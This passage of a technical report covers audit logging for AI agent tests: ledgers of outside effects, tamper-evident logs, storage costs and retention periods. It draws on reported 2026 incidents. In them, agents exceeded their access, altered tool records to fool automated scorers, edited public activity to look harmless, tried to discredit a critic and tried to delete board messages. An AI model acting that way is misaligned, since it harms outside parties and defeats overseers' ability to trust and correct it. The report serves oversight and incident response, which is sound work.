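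AISI needed GitHub's help in the same way, and told GitHub about the agents' activity before publishing its account. One action can leave many objects, so a count of 19 actions would not have been enough for the clean-up. For example, the ledger would need a separate identifier for each of the 145 repositories from a single run.

An agent may use what an earlier agent left behind. On GitHub, one of AISI's agents left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and other artefacts, and later agents followed those instructions. At OpenAI on 19 July, agents using a different model found key material that earlier agents had left on the mirror, and used it to regain administrator access. Developers should therefore clean up everything listed in the ledger before running a similar test again.

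They should also save a copy of each item before removing it. When somebody publicly questioned the pull request in AISI's test, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. SC Media adds that the agent used a second account to try to discredit the student who had given the warning. A ledger that held only the current state would have contained the harmless version, so each row needs a history of changes, preferably with a copy saved when the agent first made the item.

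The ledger needs a different layout when there are very many items. According to the AI Incident Database, the shortened links were created on 9–13 July, at a rate of roughly 200,000 a day. Nobody can review that many rows, so the ledger could have had one row for the link service, with a count and a file listing every link. OpenAI could then have sent the file to Hugging Face and the link service and asked them to check it.

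### What the remote service's logs add

The developer's ledger records what the agent did and what it could see afterwards. The remote service's operator knows what its system did in response and whether anyone else encountered the result. In the package case, only PyPI could supply the times of downloads that didn't involve the agent.

Hugging Face concluded from its records that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets, which seemed to be related to the hacking tests, and no customer records except operational data about searches. An agent's transcript could show some of those accesses but could not rule out further ones.

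Remote logs are also incomplete evidence of who acted. Someone using a stolen credential is logged as its owner, and a request sent through a relay is logged as coming from the relay. The developer's and the service's records are most useful when the developer supplies the accounts, addresses and times, and the service returns the matching entries with its own timestamps.

Anyone matching an outside effect to the run that caused it has to do so before the service deletes its logs. Each service chooses how long to keep its logs, and may keep some kinds of event longer than others. In 2025, GitHub kept most entries in an organisation's audit log for 180 days, but kept those for Git activity, such as copying a repository, for only seven.

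Keeping log entries for only seven days is very short for an incident like this. OpenAI's agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code in the first hour of 13 July, and OpenAI linked the incident to its agents on 20 July. A service that deleted such entries after seven days would have been deleting the evidence while the two companies were exchanging information.

Other affected parties found out much later. According to Swarm traces, Parse, a startup whose founders later investigated the shortened links, learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June. If Parse had kept its logs for only 60 days, all the June entries would have been gone by then.

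A developer should therefore ask the services its agents contacted to preserve their logs as soon as it has identified those services, even if it doesn't yet know which run was responsible or whether it did any harm. The request should include the known usernames, addresses and credential fingerprints, and a UTC time range wide enough to allow for clock errors.

Finding no evidence of tampering is less reassuring when logs are missing, because the finding depends on how thorough the search was and what records were available. In its July disclosure, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, but said that it had verified its container images and published packages as clean. Verification involves checking the items themselves, for instance by comparing them with known good copies.

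Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that an agent read a customer database. They search the access logs and find nothing. If the logs would have recorded 90% of such reads, the chance falls to about 2% (0.2 × 0.1 divided by 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8). If half the logs have expired and the rest are patchy, so that they would have recorded only 30% of them, the chance is still about 15%. The company could announce "no evidence of access" in both cases.

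OpenAI reports that its agents replaced a trusted software image on the package mirror with their own version, and that it found no evidence of any other workload downloading or running the replacement. This is good evidence that none did if the mirror recorded every download and OpenAI still had the complete log. However, agents had administrator access to the mirror for part of July and might have been able to change its records. Logs from the machines that would have run the image would be better evidence because they come from a separate source.

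Developers can make such statements much more useful by naming the records checked and the period they cover. PyPI can check the statement "PyPI's complete token log for 14 May to 14 June contains no use of this token after 09:21:09 UTC on 14 May", but it learns very little from "No evidence that anyone misused the token".

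## Keeping logs from being altered or deleted

A developer's statement about its logs is worth little if somebody could have altered the logs first. An agent may try to hide from an automated scorer how it got its answer. An intruder who breaks into the developer's systems will usually try to remove the traces. The developer itself has a motive to soften a record that could make it lose customers or a lawsuit. An agent normally controls only its sandbox, and an intruder controls only the systems they have broken into, but the developer controls nearly everything, including any keys that protect the log.

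A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect any later change or deletion. It doesn't prevent either, so developers also need to keep the log where few people and programs can access it.

### Altered records in the OpenAI incident

Wijk and colleagues found altered tool records in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

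The 7% is a share of about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had selected most of them because the agents used the message board, so the figure isn't an estimate for its agents in general. At least 96 transcripts contained clear alterations, and the ones found were small, obvious tests. The investigators also looked for subtler alterations and found none, but could not rule them out.

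OpenAI's statement covers only the attempts OpenAI noticed and the copies its graders and monitors read. The two reports conflict if those copies are the same as the transcripts the investigators received, but not if they differ. To settle this, an outsider would need to know which program wrote each copy. Both reports indicate that the agents were trying to fool automated scorers, with little sign that they tried to mislead people.

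Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on OpenAI for the transcripts. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no redactions, but they had no independent copy for comparison. The message board was on the package mirror, which agents later controlled as administrators. Some agents tried to edit or delete messages there. Wijk and colleagues saw no attempt succeed, but they couldn't rule out that some had.

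### Storing the log out of reach

NIST's control AU-9, reproduced in The Art of Service's *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information*, requires organisations to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion, and to alert designated people when they detect any of these. An agent that controls the logging program can falsify an entry before it reaches storage, so the program should run outside the agent's sandbox, preferably on another machine.

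AU-9 also has optional enhancements. One for high-impact systems, *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components* (text on STIGViewer), has an organisation store its records on a physically different system, so that breaking into the monitored machine doesn't also compromise its log.

The log store should have its own administrators and passwords too. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over a cluster of machines in the company's cloud. They could probably have reached a log store in that cluster, no matter how many machines separated it from the sandbox. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models may attack the control environment.

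Log entries should travel one way, from the harness to the store, so the harness's login should let it add entries but not read, change or delete them. For the riskiest tests, a developer can use a data diode, a device that physically carries data in only one direction. The drawback is that the store can't confirm to the harness that an entry arrived.

Entries can be altered or deleted until they reach the store. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) calls the delay between an event and its log entry the tamper window. Some designs for operating-system logs eliminate this window by sending every event to unchangeable storage before the computer can continue. This slows a busy computer considerably and requires special hardware.

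Agents make tool calls far less often than an operating system handles events, so a harness can wait for the store to confirm each entry before running the command without slowing the agent much. Even if each confirmation took 10 milliseconds, the wait would have added less than 20 seconds in total to the 1,882 actions of the Mythos 5 package run.

Write-once storage protects entries after they arrive. Another AU-9 enhancement calls for hardware that makes rewriting impossible. Under the guidance on myctrl.tools, recordable discs qualify, but USB drives and tapes with a write-protection switch don't, because somebody can flip the switch. Discs are impractical for large agent logs, but many cloud services offer a software alternative called object lock, which prevents a file from being deleted before a set date. Developers need to check the settings, since some versions let an administrator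 lift the lock. Write-once storage also makes it harder to erase personal data.

Heartbeats can show that entries are missing from the end of a log, which sequence numbers alone can't. A heartbeat is a short message containing the latest sequence number, which the harness sends at fixed intervals even when the agent is idle. If a heartbeat gives the number 1,405 and the store's last entry is 1,402, three entries are missing or late. If the heartbeats stop without a closing entry, the store should alert somebody. An intruder who controls the harness can keep sending normal-looking heartbeats, so heartbeats mainly help detect crashes, network failures and clumsy interference.

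### Hash chains

A hash chain makes each entry's fingerprint depend on all the entries before it:

```
h_i = H(h_{i-1} || m_i)
```

Here m_i is entry number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two pieces of data. The chain begins with an agreed value, h_0. A three-entry chain might look like this, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters.

```
h_0 = 0000

m_1 = "1401 build package"     h_1 = H(0000 || m_1) = 3fa1
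m_2 = "1402 upload package"    h_2 = H(3fa1 || m_2) = 9c07
m_3 = "1403 check registry"    h_3 = H(9c07 || m_3) = e452
```

Suppose somebody changes the second entry to "1402 list files". A checker who recomputes its hash gets 71bd, which doesn't match the stored 9c07. If the editor has also replaced 9c07 with 71bd, the third hash no longer matches, because H(71bd || m_3) is 05d8 and the log has e452. The editor can replace e452 too, but anyone who kept a copy of it can still detect the change.

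Deleting entries from the end of the log leaves no such mismatch. If somebody deletes the third entry and its hash, the first two still give 3fa1 and 9c07, the same values they gave when the log had only two entries. Only someone who knows there was a third entry, or has a copy of its hash, can detect the deletion.

The entries also need one exact encoding, because the same fields in a different order produce a different hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a binary format with fixed rules for this reason.

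They tested their recorder by tampering with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the final event. These results assume an intruder who doesn't recompute the later hashes. Someone who controlled the logging machine could recompute them all and leave a chain with no visible fault. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a similar chain for decisions about what agents may do, acknowledges that a complete rewrite can be detected only by comparing the chain with a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere.

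### Forward-secure keys

A secret key can stop an intruder from recomputing old entries, provided the intruder can't find it. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Event auditing system*, a US patent, addressed the problem of protecting information on a machine that its owner can't trust. The approach now known as forward security changes the key after every entry. In a simplified form:

```
t_i     = MAC(k_i, m_i)      tag for entry i
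k_{i+1} = H(k_i)             next key; the system then erases k_i
```

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that only someone with the key can compute. An auditor keeps the first key on another machine and can derive all the later ones from it. An intruder who breaks in at entry 1,500 and finds the current key can forge that entry and everything after it, but can't run the hash function backwards to recover the key for entry 1,402.

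This protects the developer's older entries from an intruder, but not from the developer, who could have kept a copy of the first key. It also doesn't necessarily stop someone from deleting entries from the end of the log. Zhao and colleagues point out that an earlier system was vulnerable to this because it stored readable tags beside the log. Their own system, NITRO, encrypts the tags.

According to *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026), schemes with changing keys need careful key management, and checking the log means going through the entries in order.

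Tamper protection can also make a logger lose entries. In seven stress tests that Zhao and colleagues ran on operating-system logs, QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, lost between 31% and 98% of its log data, while NITRO lost at most about 2.2%. Tool calls are much less frequent than the events in these tests, but the results are relevant to developers who also record the processes and files in a sandbox. These developers should compare loggers on data loss before comparing their cryptography, because cryptography can't protect entries that the logger dropped.

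### Merkle trees

Checking one entry against the final hash of a chain requires all the entries after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the resulting hashes in pairs, until only one hash, the root, remains.

```
                root = H(a || b)
               /                \
      a = H(l_1 || l_2)    b = H(l_3 || l_4)
        /        \            /        \
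      l_1        l_2        l_3        l_4
     H(m_1)     H(m_2)     H(m_3)     H(m_4)
```

To prove that the third entry is in this log, the developer supplies the entry and two hashes, l_4 and a. The checker computes l_3 from the entry, then b from l_3 and l_4, then the root from a and b. If the result matches a root that the checker already trusts, the entry is in the log. A developer could use this to show PyPI the entry about its registry without revealing the other three.

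Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold, so a proof for one of n entries takes at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. A log of 10 million entries needs 24 levels, because 23 levels hold only about 8.4 million (2²³). The proof therefore contains at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long. With a plain hash chain and 512-byte entries, the checker might need 5 gigabytes of data.

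Crosby and Wallach adapted these trees to tamper-evident logs in 2009. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports that their proofs for a log of 80 million events took only 3 kilobytes.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses the same structure on a very large scale. Its 2021 standard, RFC 9162, also defines a consistency proof, which shows that a newer version of the log contains the whole older version unchanged, with any new entries at the end. The standard puts one byte in front of entries and a different byte in front of pairs before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry. The diagram omits these bytes.

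### Outside witnesses

A developer that holds all the data can build two valid trees from different versions of the same log. For example, it could give an affected company a log in which action 1402 is a package upload, and give a regulator one in which the same action is a harmless file listing. Each log matches its own root, so neither the company nor the regulator can detect the discrepancy alone.

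A witness is an independent organisation that keeps track of the roots. The developer regularly sends it the latest root and the number of entries, with a consistency proof. The witness signs the new root only if it extends the last one it signed. If the company and the regulator both require a root signed by the witness, the developer can't satisfy them with conflicting logs. The witness receives only hashes and a count, so it learns almost nothing about the agent's work. The witness could collude with the developer, but the log's readers can reduce this risk by requiring signatures from several witnesses.

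Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested whether their verifier could detect conflicting versions of a log. It detected all ten alternative logs when it had an outside record of the roots, and none without one.

The less often the developer sends a root, the more of the log it could rewrite unnoticed. At one event per second, sending a root after every 100 events leaves a window of up to 100 seconds, while sending one after every 1,000 leaves up to about 17 minutes. Sending a root only once a day would be much too slow for an incident like the Mythos 5 package, which was online for about an hour.

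Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. They estimate that publishing a root every 100 events would cost $6,885 for 100,000 events on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The estimates are based on measured transaction sizes and assumed prices. They say the main advantage is that the parties to a dispute don't have to agree on a trusted intermediary in advance.

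This is a reasonable point for agents, since a developer can't know beforehand whose systems an agent will enter. But an affected party could still decide afterwards to trust an established timestamping service, and Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't test their system against one. They accept that such a service may be cheaper and simpler when both sides trust it.

A model provider can independently confirm the logs of customers who build their own agents. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the researchers' own record exactly. This check doesn't work when a company such as OpenAI tests its own model, because it is then both developer and provider.

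If OpenAI had sent roots to an outside witness in July, Wijk and colleagues could have checked that the transcripts they received matched those OpenAI had stored at the time. They would also have needed a complete list of runs to know whether any transcripts were missing.

### Tamper-evident designs for agents

Common agent software offers little protection against tampering with logs. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote them. Thirteen had no such protection. The other three kept a log designed only for adding entries, but the framework itself wrote it. The researchers used a language model to assess the frameworks, and a model from another company agreed with fifteen of the sixteen verdicts.

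Researchers have proposed several alternatives since 2025. The designs in this table are specifically for agents, except NITRO, which is for operating-system logs in general.

| Design | Main protection | Measured cost or loss | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Hash chain, Merkle tree and published roots | 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 and 272 for plain logging | Actions that bypass the recorder |
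| Zhang | Merkle tree in a program that checks each action | Median under 1.3 milliseconds per action, about 400 actions a second | An administrator who rebuilds the tree |
| Dai and colleagues | Second record outside the harness | 1.08 times the size of the harness's records, or 2.78 times as stored | An operator who rewrites the second record |
| Zhao and colleagues (NITRO) | Forward-secure keys | Up to about 2.2% of log data lost in stress tests | Entries made after a break-in |

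An extra 27 microseconds per event is insignificant for an agent whose tool calls take a second or more. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, on about one event in a hundred because it also had to sign a root. A developer can run this signing in the background. Most of their tests used synthetic events, and the real agent transcripts contained only 38 events, so the figures are better evidence about speed than about reliability over a long run.

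Zhang's 400 actions a second would be enough for one agent but could be too slow for a single log shared by tens of thousands of agents, as in OpenAI's tests. The tree itself is unlikely to be the bottleneck, since the device-log pipeline in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* handled more than 130,000 entries a second.

*NovaFabric* seals the record of a complete run with a signature, a trusted timestamp and an entry in a Merkle tree. This makes it convenient to hand the record to an investigator. But the seal can't show whether somebody changed the record while the agent was still working, so the harness would also need to chain the entries during the run.

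### False and incomplete records

All these methods preserve what somebody wrote, even if it was false. Dai and colleagues made a coding harness falsify its own records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The harness's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Ordinary software faults can also leave gaps in logs. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, omitted some of the model's tool calls from its saved records. The records looked complete, and a hash chain would not have revealed the gaps because it detects only changes made after records are added to it.

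Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, one model that read them flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no method of reading a log can rule out unrecorded actions. Suppose a log lists three emails, all of which a person approved. The agent may have sent only those three, or it may have sent a fourth without approval and not recorded it. The log, its signatures and its hash chain are identical in both cases. Any check that uses only the log must give the same answer in both, so it can't reliably confirm that a person approved every email.

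The same work quotes a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which states that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". A developer could meet that requirement with a log that omits the fourth email.

The remedy is a record that the harness doesn't write. Dai and colleagues recorded the traffic between the harness and the model, and the processes and files in the sandbox, then compared these records with the harness's own log. In one set of runs, using rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations. In the 84 clean records, they flagged no invented or changed entries, and the only omissions they flagged were SWE-agent's missing calls. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so these results may not hold for runs that last days.

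When the harness wrote a false test result in the log and gave the model the same result, the model's traffic contained it too, so the process records were essential. The sandbox had separately recorded whether the test program succeeded, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where the test had failed. If an agent might take over the sandbox, egress records can provide a further check from outside it.

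It is much easier to show that a log is incomplete than that it is complete. One unlogged email that the agent can be shown to have sent is enough to prove a gap. To show that there are no gaps, the developer needs something like a mail server that handles every email and keeps a full log that neither the agent nor the team running it can change.

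## Log volume, storage cost and retention periods

A tamper-evident log is no help once the developer has deleted it. Developers delete logs to save money and to hold less private information. Cost is often the weaker reason, because most agent records are cheap to store if the harness doesn't save the same text hundreds of times.

### Full-context and incremental logging

A model normally keeps no memory between requests, so the harness sends it the whole transcript so far at every turn (one tool call, its result and the reasoning around them). Software that saves each request in full therefore saves the first turn again with every later one. If each turn adds k bytes, the log of a run with n turns grows like this:

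```
full context at every turn    k + 2k + 3k + ... + nk  =  k·n(n+1)/2
only what is new              k + k + k + ... + k     =  k·n
```

If an agent runs for 1,000 turns and each turn adds 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), that is about 8,000 bytes of new text per turn, at about 4 bytes per token. An incremental log, which stores only the new text, would take up about 8 MB. A full-context log, which stores the whole context again at every turn, would take up about 4 GB.

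Compacting to a short summary every 100 turns would shrink the full-context log to about 0.4 GB, still 50 times the size of the incremental log.

With incremental logging, an investigator has to rebuild the model's context at a given turn from the earlier entries, and one missing entry makes the result wrong. The harness can store a hash of the full context at every turn so that the investigator can check the rebuilt version, which adds only 32 KB to the whole run. Also saving a complete copy of the context every 100 turns would add 44 MB, which seems worthwhile for risky tests.

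### A cost model for transcripts

While looking for further incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, which gives an idea of how many a large developer may hold. The calculation below uses an assumed size of 200 KB per transcript, or 25 turns of 8,000 bytes. The prices, which vary by region, come from Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* and are converted from hourly to monthly rates at 730 hours a month. A gibibyte (GiB) is about 1.07 GB.

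```python
GIB = 2**30

# Assumptions: replace these with your own
runs       = 481_000_000      # number of transcripts
turns      = 25               # turns per transcript
turn_bytes = 2_000 * 4        # tokens per turn x bytes per token

# List prices for one region, in dollars
standard, archive = 0.020, 0.0012    # per GiB per month
write_std, write_arc = 0.005, 0.05   # per 1,000 files written

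new_only = runs * turn_bytes * turns
full     = new_only * (turns + 1) / 2

for size in (new_only, full):
    print(size / 1e12, size / GIB * standard, size / GIB * archive)
print(runs / 1000 * write_std, runs / 1000 * write_arc)
```

Incremental logs of all 481 million transcripts take up about 96 TB and cost roughly $1,790 a month in standard storage, or $108 in archive storage. Full-context logs take up 1,251 TB and cost about $23,300 a month in standard storage, or $1,400 in archive storage. These estimates exclude compression, which would lower them, and backup copies, which would raise them.

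The cost estimate depends heavily on the assumed run length. If all 481 million runs had 1,000 turns and took up 8 MB each, even the incremental logs would cost about $72,000 a month in standard storage. Anthropic's four incidents came from runs with 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the transcripts that matter most may be much longer than average.

Fees for writing small files can exceed the cost of storing them. Writing 481 million separate transcripts to Google Cloud's archive class would cost about $24,000, as much as storing them there for 18 years. Bundling 1,000 transcripts into each file would reduce the fee to $24. According to AWS's price list, *Amazon S3*, two of Amazon's archive classes add 40 KB of billable data to every file, so a 2 KB log entry stored on its own would be billed as 42 KB.

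Archive storage suits only records that the developer will keep for a long time and rarely read. Google Cloud bills each file in its archive class for at least 365 days, even if the customer deletes it sooner. Reading all 96 TB once would cost about $4,500.

### Network records, indexes and queries

Packet capture needs far more storage than flow records. Capturing all the traffic on a full 1 Gbit/s link would produce 125 MB a second, or 10.8 TB a day. Flow records for the same link would take up about 17 GB a day, assuming 1,000 connections a second and two 100-byte records for each connection.

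| Record for one full link | Size | Standard storage per month |
|---|---|---|
| Flow records for a year | 6.3 TB | $117 |
| Packet capture for 72 hours | 32.4 TB | $603 |
| Packet capture for a year | 3,942 TB | $73,400 |

Most sandboxes use a small part of their link's capacity, so real captures will usually be smaller. The ratio between the two kinds of record also depends on the traffic, because a scan makes many tiny connections while a large download may make only one.

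Searching the logs costs extra. In one worked example, AWS prices a vector index of 500 million items, about one for each of Anthropic's transcripts. A vector index represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers so that software can find similar texts. Storage costs $176.52 a month, uploads $98.07 and queries $1,045.88.

That example assumes 10 million queries a month, far more than a team of investigators would make. At the same prices, queries would cost more than storage only if there were more than about 1.7 million a month. An automated monitor that checks every new action against past ones could easily exceed that.

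Having an AI model read the transcripts costs much more than storing them. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. If each contained 50,000 tokens, Claude read 460 billion tokens, which would cost $460,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million. That is more than the cost of keeping all 481 million transcripts in standard storage for 20 years. A developer running its own model may have quite different costs, but it should budget for reading its logs as well as storing them.

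In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) cautioned against feeding all logs into one analytics platform and treating that as the main record, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. Costs rise with volume, and the platform may alter or summarise events as it takes them in. Developers can avoid both problems by keeping the original logs in cheap storage and indexing only the fields that investigators search.

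### Retention periods in standards and law

A retention period is how long an organisation keeps a record before deleting it. Until this year, the most detailed rules for US federal agencies were in memorandum M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), which set minimum periods for each type of log. Agencies had to keep nearly all types, including login records, name lookups, flow records and proxy logs, in active storage for 12 months and then in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower to use, for another 18. They had to keep some Google Cloud logs in active storage for only six months.

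Packet captures had to be kept for only 72 hours. A CISA spokesperson said in Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) that this was long enough to help confirm whether an alert was malicious, while limiting storage costs.

The White House budget office replaced M-21-31 with M-26-14 on 22 May 2026. The new memo, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), states that keeping vast quantities of data without clear utility had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies must now keep their logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The rule also covers systems that contractors run for agencies, but not national security systems.

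Barmettler (2026) points out in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* that an agency can misread the new rule, because the memorandum's "Advanced" maturity level requires only three months of searchable logs but the six-month minimum still applies. Barmettler, who works for a company that sells logging services, adds that CISA tells agencies in its guidance to log prompts, model outputs and the actions of AI agents.

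M-26-14 doesn't set a separate retention period for packet capture. The news site MeriTalk reported that the National Archives had set its own 72-hour minimum for agencies, and M-26-14 leaves such records schedules in place.

NIST's *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (SP 800-92), published in 2006, is voluntary for private companies. Its example retention periods range from one or two weeks for low-impact systems to between three and 12 months for high-impact ones. NIST issued a draft revision in 2023. M-21-31 had instructed the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, to include the memorandum's requirements in the next revision, but that instruction ended when the memorandum did.

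PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires businesses to keep logs for 12 months and have the latest three months immediately available, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *IT Log and Record Retention Requirements*. Card companies and banks enforce the standard through contracts with the businesses that handle card data.

The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so an internal hacking test of an unreleased model would probably fall outside it. The rules for many high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so developers need to check which date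 applies to them.

| Rule | Minimum | Who has to follow it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-21-31 | Mostly 12 months active plus 18 months cold; packet capture 72 hours | US federal agencies | Rescinded in May 2026 |
| M-26-14 | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 | US federal agencies, including systems run for them | In force |
| SP 800-92 | Examples from 1 week to 12 months | Nobody, unless another rule or contract requires it | Guidance from 2006, with a draft revision |
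| PCI DSS | 12 months, the latest 3 immediately available | Organisations handling payment card data | In force through contracts |
| EU AI Act | 6 months | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Start date depends on the system |

None of these rules clearly sets a minimum retention period for logs of the tests behind the 2026 incidents, so developers have to choose one. The time it took to discover those incidents is probably the best guide.

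### How long incidents go unnoticed

On 24 July 2026, Anthropic identified three incidents, the earliest from April. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

Any transcript from January would have been at least six months old by the end of July. A developer that deleted transcripts after six months could therefore have erased the January transcript before anyone found the incident. Anthropic evidently kept its transcripts for longer, but these dates suggest that the AI Act's six-month minimum is too short to use as a deletion deadline.

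A shorter retention limit would have deleted more records. With a 90-day limit, any transcript from before 25 April would have been gone by 24 July. OpenAI's investigation began on 19 July, 90 days after the earliest known file that its agents wrote to the package mirror. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* recommends keeping logs available for analysis for 90 to 180 days, with a separate setting for long-term storage. A developer that skipped the long-term setting could have lost the January record even if it kept logs for 180 days.

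These delays probably understate the problem. An incident is much harder to discover after its records have expired, so the known cases are biased towards those found before then.

Investigators also need the records after an incident is discovered. Anthropic's agreement with METR for an independent investigation runs for an initial eight weeks and includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. If a developer takes eight months to find an incident and outsiders need two more to review it, the records must be kept for ten months. Twelve months is therefore a sensible minimum for full transcripts of agent tests, and it leaves only two months to spare.

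### Tiered retention

A developer can keep different records for different periods. The scheme below is for a developer's own tests, since some customers' agreements rule out storage altogether. It assumes 481 million new transcripts a year, 500 bytes of metadata per action, one network link running at full capacity, and a higher-risk share of 5%. It uses the same prices as before, plus $0.004 per GiB per month for Coldline, a middle storage class.

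| Record | Keep for | Storage | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata for every run | 5 years | Standard | $560 |
| Full content of every run | 12 months | Standard for 6 months, then Coldline | $1,075 |
| Full content of higher-risk runs | 3 years | As above, then archive | $11 extra |
| Flow records | 12 months | Standard | $117 |
| Packet capture | 7 days | Standard | $1,408 |

Storage costs a total of about $3,200 a month once every tier is full, excluding fees for writing, indexing and searching. Packet capture costs the most, although the developer keeps it for only a week.

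The metadata consists of the action log without its full arguments and results, plus the ledger of outside effects. The five-year retention period is a judgement, but the metadata is small enough that keeping it longer would cost little. If an affected party found an unfamiliar account three years later, the developer could still identify the run that created it.

Keeping packet captures for seven days is a compromise. At the UK AI Security Institute, the alert came about three days after agents began acting out of scope, so a 72-hour limit could already have erased the earliest traffic. At OpenAI, the alert on 19 July came ten days after an agent first reached the internet. A seven-day limit would have erased the first days of traffic, and investigators would have needed flow records and service logs to cover them.

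Keeping the full content of every run in standard storage for three years would cost about $5,400 a month. For transcripts of this size, storage cost gives a large developer little reason to delete anything within three years. Privacy is a better reason, since the transcripts may contain other people's data. Storage cost matters more for developers with much longer runs or heavy use of packet capture.

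### Preservation holds

A preservation hold stops the deletion of particular records until somebody lifts the hold. *Cloud Audit Logging and Preservation Hardening Cheat Sheet* (Reed, 2026) warns that a longer retention setting can't bring back logs that have already expired. Developers therefore need a way to start a hold quickly.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, includes collecting and retaining evidence among ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate agents. It also covers near-misses, events that stop short of an incident but carry a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A near-miss should also trigger a hold on log deletion. At OpenAI, the three failed requests to outside addresses on 6 July would have qualified, and a hold that day would have preserved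 records from before the breach.

A hold could work as follows:

1. An alert, a near-miss or a message from an affected party starts the hold automatically.
2. The hold covers the run's transcript, action log and model checkpoint, along with the network records for its sandbox.
3. It also covers other runs of the same test and the logs of any shared services, starting at least a week before the alert.
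4. Software copies the records that will expire soonest, usually packet capture, to write-once storage.
5. A named person reviews the hold within a few days, then widens, keeps or releases it and records the reason.

The program that deletes old logs should check the list of holds before every deletion. If it can't read the list, it should stop deleting and alert somebody, because a full disk is easier to fix than lost evidence.

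Automatic holds will also preserve records for false alarms. One day of packet capture from a full link costs about $200 a month to keep on hold, so a developer with frequent alerts needs the review in the last step.

### When a developer misjudges the risk

Tiered retention works only if developers know which runs are risky, and the 2026 incidents give good reason to doubt that they do. Anthropic acknowledged that a test range containing only fictional scenarios can appear low-risk because nothing inside it is real. The test configuration was also supposed to block internet access, so a rule that kept logs longer only for internet-connected tests would have put the Mythos 5 run in the shorter-retention tier. After the incidents prompted a review, Anthropic's first selection of transcripts from runs that might have had internet access missed some.

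The scheme reduces the damage from such mistakes by keeping the full content of every run for a year. A run wrongly placed in the lower-risk tier misses the extra two years of retention, but its transcript would have survived the delays seen so far. Developers can also classify runs by what the agent is able to do. Hacking tools, disabled safeguards or an unreleased model should each put a run in the higher-risk tier, whatever the configuration indicates about the network. If an egress record later shows an unexpected connection, software can move the run to that tier automatically.

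A developer could also keep a random 1% of ordinary runs for three years. The sample would probably not include any particular misclassified run, but reviewers could use it to estimate how often the classification is wrong.

The developer would still lose the transcript of a misjudged run that raised no alert for more than a year, and would have only the metadata. That should be enough to warn the affected party but may not show what data the agent took.

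## Personal data, secrets and customer confidentiality in logs

Storage is cheap enough for a developer to keep every transcript for years, but a transcript can contain almost anything that an agent has read:

- users' prompts, which may include medical, legal or financial details
- customers' source code and documents
- data from affected parties, who may never have dealt with the developer
- working credentials, such as passwords and access tokens

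Agents obtained affected parties' data and credentials in the 2026 incidents, and a log that records full results holds a second copy of whatever the agents read. This makes the log worth stealing, because an intruder could use the credentials in it to enter systems the agent never touched. An employee who can read the log for debugging could do the same. Opponents in a lawsuit can also demand the log.

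### The New York Times preservation order

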